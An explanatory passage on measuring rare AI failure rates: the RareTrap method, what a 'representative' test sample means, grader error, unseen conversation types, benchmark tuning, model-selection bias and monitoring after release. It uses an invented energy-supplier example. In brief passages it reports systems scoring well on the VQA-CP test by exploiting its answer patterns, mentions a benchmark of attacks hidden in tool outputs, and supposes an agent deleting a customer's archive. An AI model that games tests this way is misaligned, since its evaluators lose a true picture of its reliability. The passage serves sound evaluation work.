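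The random prompts need a precisely defined distribution. RareTrap draws 200 random numbers from a bell curve and converts them into 40 points in the space where a small language model represents its tokens. It then replaces each point with the nearest token. In step 3, RareTrap makes small changes to the 200 numbers, using an acceptance rule that preserves the original distribution above each threshold.

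The resulting probability applies to strings of 40 tokens chosen without regard to grammar or meaning. Real users rarely send such strings, and Eshra and colleagues state that their figures do not estimate how often failures occur in deployment. They intend the method for comparing models on the same set of prompts.

Even when used only to compare models, the result depends on which small model supplies the tokens. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B gave replies of at least 20,000 tokens to 54.5% of prompts built from its own tokens, but to 0.9% of those built with a small Qwen model. In another comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was more prone to endless repetition than Qwen3.8-27B with either of two small models, but its rate was 1.2 times as high with one and 7 times as high with the other.

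The researchers compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, running RareTrap five times in each. In every case, its average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

Ties can make the estimate too low. If ties leave 300 of the 1,000 replies at or above the threshold length, the probability of reaching it is 0.3, but the formula still uses 0.1. Ties can also stop the procedure from making progress. When the researchers used 100 random numbers instead of 200 with Qwen3-14B, the first two thresholds were both 275 tokens, and they reported no estimate for that setting.

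The method also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually towards the failure. Reply length works well because a prompt that produces 8,000 tokens may be a small change away from one that produces 20,000. Other failures may have no intermediate stages. An agent either deletes a customer's archive or doesn't, and a prompt that makes it delete a temporary file may be no closer to causing that failure than any other prompt. Without a useful measure of near misses, the method does no better than random sampling.

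## Choosing a test distribution and describing how it was chosen

Every failure rate applies to a particular distribution of cases. RareTrap's figure of one in 3,000, for example, describes strings of random tokens, not the questions people ask. Evaluators therefore have to decide which cases a test should represent and tell readers how they chose the test cases. Many simply call the test "representative", which can mean several things.

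### What "representative" can mean

In four papers published in 1979 and 1980, the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller sorted out the ways in which writers used the term "representative sample". Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, applied their account to AI datasets. Sometimes the term was only praise with no reasoning behind it, and sometimes it stood in for a sampling method that the writer went on to describe. The other four meanings are more specific:

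- A miniature has the same proportions as the population.
- A sample with good coverage includes every relevant kind of case, in whatever proportions.
- A typical case is close to the average or ideal of its group.
- In a random sample, nothing has favoured some cases over others.

Suppose an energy supplier wants to test its customer-service assistant on 1,000 conversations. (All figures for this supplier are invented.) The table shows four possible tests and how many conversations each might contain on each topic.

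| | Share of use | Miniature | Coverage | Typical cases | One random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills | 70% | 700 | 250 | 1,000 | 683 |
| Moving home | 20% | 200 | 250 | 0 | 214 |
| Faults | 9.8% | 98 | 250 | 0 | 103 |
| Suspected gas leaks | 0.2% | 2 | 250 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest gap from share of use | – | 0 | 45 points | 30 points | 1.7 points |
| Entropy | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.39 | 0 | 0.82 |

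The miniature contains only two gas leaks, too few to learn how the system handles them. The coverage test contains plenty, but its unweighted failure rate would be wrong for the service as a whole. The random draw contains none, which happens in about 13.5% of random samples of this size.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard suggest judging a miniature by its distance from the population, and coverage by a measure of diversity such as entropy. If sᵢ is the share of test cases on topic i, the entropy is −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ, which is highest when all topics are equally common. But the random draw has slightly higher entropy than the miniature even though it is missing a whole topic, so an evaluator who cares about a particular group should count its cases directly.

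No sample can match its population in every respect. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out that a sample can be representative on one parameter but not on another. Even a sample that matches several parameters separately can fail to match how they combine. If 10% of conversations are in Polish and 10% are about faults, a test can match both shares without containing any Polish conversations about faults.

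*Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) describes how statisticians once tried to get around this by choosing samples that matched the population on known averages, hoping that the unknown averages would match too. A group with average left arms can be used to estimate the length of people's right arms because the two lengths are closely related. The language and length of a conversation are probably much less closely related to whether an assistant will fail in it.

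In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman proposed defining "a representative method of sampling" instead of a representative sample. An evaluator can report how they selected the cases and what chance each had of being included, even though nobody can check that a sample matches the population in every way that matters. Readers can then work out what the result applies to.

Papers that introduce datasets often use the term "representative" in other ways. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard reviewed 108 such papers from NeurIPS 2021, a machine-learning conference. About 61% used the term to mean coverage and 14% to mean a miniature, while 9% claimed representativeness without justifying it. Some papers used several meanings at once.

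### From the target population to the test cases

The evaluator first chooses the target population, including the unit to count, such as conversations or customers. Suppose 5% of the supplier's customers account for half of all conversations, and the assistant fails in 0.1% of these customers' conversations and 1% of everyone else's. The failure rate across all conversations is 0.55%. But if the evaluator picks customers at random and takes one conversation from each, the expected failure rate is about 0.96%. The first rate is useful for predicting the total number of failures, and the second is closer to what most customers experience.

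The sampling frame is the list or stream from which the evaluator draws cases. In 1936 the American magazine Literary Digest polled people on a list of 10 million names, taken mostly from telephone directories and car registrations. The list left out many poorer voters, and the magazine wrongly predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose the presidential election.

Conversation logs have similar gaps. OpenAI's, for example, left out customers on its Enterprise plan. Some gaps distort the measured failure rate because the assistant fails more or less often in the missing conversations. Suppose the energy supplier's log omits the 4% of conversations that the assistant hands over to a person, and the assistant fails in 2% of these and 0.1% of the rest. The true failure rate is about 0.18%, but the log gives 0.1%. A larger sample from the same log would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but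 wouldn't bring it closer to the true rate.

Evaluators also exclude cases that are in the frame, often for good practical reasons. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared agents on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool outputs. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the scenarios that every agent had attempted. This left 478 of the 7,735 scenarios and only one of the 15 families of attack.

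An evaluator may oversample some kinds of messages, such as reports of suspected gas leaks, perhaps finding them by searching for the word "gas". This search misses a customer who writes only that the kitchen smells odd and everyone has a headache. If the assistant handles explicit reports better than vague ones, the test will overstate how safely it handles gas leaks.

Weights correct for oversampling, as in the earlier calculation for unusual conversations. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) describe the standard rule, which weights each case by the inverse of its chance of inclusion. A conversation with a one-in-100 chance of selection therefore counts 100 times.

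A simpler form of weighting can make benchmark results more informative. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in use. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate. After weighting by how often each subject occurs in WildChat, the figures are about 1 and 7 per 100,000 messages, which widens the difference from roughly twofold to sixfold.

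This weighting assumes that the benchmark's requests resemble real ones on the same subject. Real messages about self-harm may come mostly from people looking for help, and a refusal could be the wrong reply to them. The weights correct for how common each subject is, but not for differences between benchmark and real requests within a subject.

The time window can also bias the sample. If the energy supplier samples conversations from July, few will be about faulty boilers or carbon monoxide. Conversations from last January would cover winter problems but not this year's prices and products. The supplier could use last winter's conversations for the main estimate and a separate sample of recent ones to look for new subjects.

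### Errors made by graders

A grader can distort a low failure rate even if it is right nearly every time. Suppose an assistant fails in 0.2% of replies, and an automatic grader flags 90% of the failures and 0.5% of the good replies. It will flag

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.005 × 99.8% ≈ 0.68%

of all replies, more than three times the true failure rate. If the evaluator knows the grader's recall r and false-alarm rate a, and the grader flags a share f of replies, the corrected failure rate is

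(f − a) / (r − a)

Here the formula gives 0.2% again, but it gives 0.09% if the evaluator mistakenly puts the false-alarm rate at 0.6%. For rare failures, it is usually safer to have people read every flagged reply, along with a random sample of the others to look for missed failures.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements. It also warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can easily score. For example, a program can check whether the assistant gave the emergency number, but the customer may also need to be told not to touch the light switches.

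### Estimating how much of future use the sample has missed

A sample may also lack types of conversation that nobody thought to list. The Good–Turing estimate, which the discussion of thin coverage applied to training data, can show how much this matters for a sample of real use. Suppose the energy supplier sorts 20,000 random conversations into types, such as "disputed meter reading after a move", and 300 types appear exactly once. The estimated share of future conversations that will be of types missing from the sample is

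300 / 20,000 = 1.5%

If f₁ types appear once and f₂ appear twice in n conversations, the standard error is approximately

√[f₁(1 − f₁/n) + 2f₂] / n

If 120 types appear twice, the standard error is 0.12 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3% to 1.7%. If the assistant receives a million conversations a month, about 15,000 of them would be of unseen types.

The estimate doesn't show what these conversations are about or how the assistant will handle them. Suppose it fails in 0.1% of conversations of the types already seen. Its overall failure rate could be anywhere from just under 0.1%, if it never fails on the unseen types, to 1.6%, if it always does. If it fails in 10% of conversations of the unseen types, those will account for about 60% of all failures, despite being a small share of all conversations.

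The estimate also depends on how finely the evaluator sorts conversations into types. If broader types leave only 60 that appear once, the estimate for the same conversations falls to 0.3%. The evaluator should therefore publish the sorting rules with the estimate.

The method assumes that conversations are independent and that use stays stable. If the supplier introduces a new tariff next month, thousands of customers may ask about it, and no one could have predicted this from the old sample. A power cut can produce hundreds of similar conversations in a day, so a type of conversation may be absent one week and common the next. The supplier can test the assumption by using one month's sample to estimate the share of conversations that will be of a new type, then checking the estimate against the next month's conversations. If the estimate was 1.5% and 4% turn out to be new, use is changing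 too fast for the method.

### Tuning a system to a known test

A test of unfamiliar conditions loses much of its value when developers know how the conditions differ. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney et al., 2020) showed this for VQA-CP, a test in which a system answers questions about pictures. Its creators had rearranged an existing dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. For questions starting with the same few words, if "yes" was the usual answer in training, "no" was usually more common in the test. A system that had only memorised the common answers would therefore do badly.

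Because the two sets of frequencies were nearly opposite, a system could also do well by favouring answers that had been rare in training. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignored the pictures and guessed at random with this bias. It got 83% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 73% for the best published method in their comparison. On familiar questions, it got only 55% right.

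Many of the published methods exploited the same pattern, sometimes unintentionally. VQA-CP had no separate set of questions for tuning, so researchers often tuned their systems on the test itself. They also usually retrained a system on a more balanced dataset before testing it on familiar questions, which hid the damage that tuning had done to the original version.

The systems Teney and colleagues studied are now old, but developers can still tune a system to a shift they know about. The paper recommends testing the same trained system on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and including several types and degrees of shift. A system that has learned to reverse one pattern is then less likely to do well on all the tests.

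Their results complicate documentation, because a full description of a test also helps developers prepare for it. One solution is to publish the sampling method but keep the test cases private. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on hidden datasets, initially for image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Hiding the cases doesn't fully solve the problem if every case differs from the training data in the same predictable way.

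### Choosing a model with the answers used to score it

Picking the model with the best test result can make it look better than it is, even when nobody tunes it. Suppose ten models each have a true failure rate of 10%, and an evaluator tests each on 100 cases. The lowest measured failure rate will be about 5.7% on average. If the evaluator reports this as the chosen model's failure rate, the model will seem nearly twice as safe as it is. Retesting the chosen model on a new sample would remove this bias.

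Bhatti and Vaddina found a version of this problem in tests of safety routers, which read each request and choose one of several models to answer it. The natural baseline is to always use the single safest model. Some evaluators identify that model from the test results themselves, which a company can't do before deployment.

Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They held out whole categories for testing and chose the single model in two ways. The table gives the average percentage of requests that led to a harmful reply.

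| Models available | Router | Single model chosen from training categories | Single model chosen from test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.3 | 23.0 | 18.7 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 16.2 | 6.5 |
| 44 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 0.0 |

The router looks worse than a single model chosen with hindsight and slightly better than one chosen without it. The small advantage is weak evidence that routing helps, because the router nearly always sent every request to the same model.

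The bias was much smaller when the researchers split the requests at random than when they made the test out-of-distribution by holding out whole categories. Hindsight lowered the single model's harm rate by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points with the random split and by 4.5 to 11.3 points with categories held out. The model that is safest on familiar categories may do badly on a new one, and an evaluator with hindsight can avoid that model.

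The size of the effect varies a lot. Only three of seven sets of safety tests met the criterion that the researchers had registered in advance. In three of the other four, some models had no recorded failures, which left little room for a difference. With all 44 models, the advantage of hindsight was 11.3 points when a reply counted as harmful if either of two judges flagged it, but 1.2 points with one of the judges alone. Hindsight can never make the single model look worse, so any bias must be in its favor.

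### What current guidance asks for

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. The guide advises them to define what they are measuring before they start, state what they have left out, and explain how the test relates to real use. It also advises them to record any changes they make to the prompts or scoring rules during the evaluation, and the effect of each change.

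The guide mainly covers capability tests. It excludes the design of new tests, the interpretation of results, agents, attempts to break safeguards, and measurements of how a model tends to behave. Much of safety evaluation therefore falls outside it, but the advice about scope and omissions applies equally there.

NIST published draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In July, NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems.

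In a companion report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. Suppose a model always gives the same answers and gets 45 of 50 questions right. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 90%. But if the 50 questions are a random sample of a larger set, the 95% confidence interval for the whole set runs from about 78% to 97%. If someone picked the questions by hand, no such interval is justified.

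The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show external validity, meaning that the results hold in real-world conditions. The AI Act will require the data used to test high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative" for their purpose. The Act doesn't define the term, so a developer still has to say which meaning applies.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) tested only for risks that their designers had specified in advance. Another 33 searched for new examples of known risks, and just two looked for unforeseen ones. Only 34% stated their blind spots, and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates, which count a rude reply and a dangerous one equally. The review examined how benchmarks are designed and did not measure where models fail, but it shows why good benchmark results are weak evidence of how a model will behave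 in unforeseen conditions.

### Watching for change after release

Even a well-chosen test distribution goes out of date, so a developer needs some way to notice. One method watches the scores that a guard model gives to incoming messages. For any score x, let F(x) be the share of reference messages with a score of at most x, and G(x) the same share among recent messages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between them:

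D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

If 90% of reference messages score below 0.2 but only 60% of recent ones do, D is at least 0.3. An alarm sounds when D exceeds a chosen threshold.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this method with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. The method detected 86.8% of the shifts without a false alarm in a matched stream with no shift. Detection took about 40 messages on average with a window of 100 messages. The shifts were large, however, because most of the new messages were harmful and the reference messages were not. On varied production traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common unless Leong reset the thresholds using similar traffic.

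The method is much worse at detecting rare changes. If 2% of messages are of a new kind, they can change the underlying distribution of scores by at most 0.02. Two samples of 100 messages from the *same* distribution typically differ by about 0.12, so the change would be indistinguishable from random variation. A larger window helps, but it delays the alarm.

Changes in scores also don't always match changes in accuracy. After a price rise, the energy supplier's assistant might get many angry but harmless messages, which would change the scores without causing any failures. The guard model might also assign the same low scores to dangerous advice about a new type of boiler as to safe advice. The supplier therefore also needs people to grade a random sample of conversations regularly.

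### A completed description

The supplier could describe its evaluation on one page as follows.

| Item | Description |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To decide whether to release version 5 of the assistant in January 2027. |
| Definition of failure | The reply gives unsafe advice about gas or electricity, reveals another customer's details, or falsely says that an action is complete. |
| Target population | Household customers' conversations with version 5 from January to March 2027. |
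| Sampling frame | A log of 800,000 household conversations with version 4 from January to March 2026. |
| Exclusions | The log omits the 6% of customers who refused the use of their data. The team also removed 24,000 conversations with photographs, which its software couldn't replay. This left 776,000. |
| Reference distribution | The 60,000 conversations in version 5's post-training data. A test conversation is unfamiliar if fewer than five of these share both its topic and its language. |
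| Sample and weights | 12,000 random familiar conversations, with a total weight of 98%, and 4,000 random unfamiliar ones, with a total weight of 2%. The weights match each group's share of the 776,000. |
| Procedure | Version 5 wrote one new reply at a random point in each conversation. |
| Graders | A language model flagged 140 replies. Two trained employees read them all and confirmed 52 failures. They also read 3,000 unflagged replies, sampled in proportion to use, and found no failures. At 95% confidence, missed failures could add up to 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate. |
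| Model selection | The team chose version 5 from three candidates using a separate sample. |
| Results | 12 failures in familiar conversations (0.1%) and 40 in unfamiliar ones (1%). The weighted rate is 0.12%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07% to 0.19% before allowing for missed failures. |
| Where failures occur | Confirmed failures were ten times as frequent in unfamiliar conversations, but these account for only about 17% of the weighted total. |
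| Unseen types | About 1.5% of conversations, estimated from a separate random sample of 20,000 from the same log. This assumes that use stays stable. |
| Not tested | Photographs, telephone calls, business customers, deliberate attacks, longer exchanges with version 5, and the tariff introduced in September 2026. |
| Public access | The supplier publishes this description but keeps the test conversations private. |
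| Expiry | 31 March 2027. The result expires sooner if the supplier changes the model, its instructions or its tools, or if more than 3% of a monthly sample belongs to types missing from the 20,000 conversations. |
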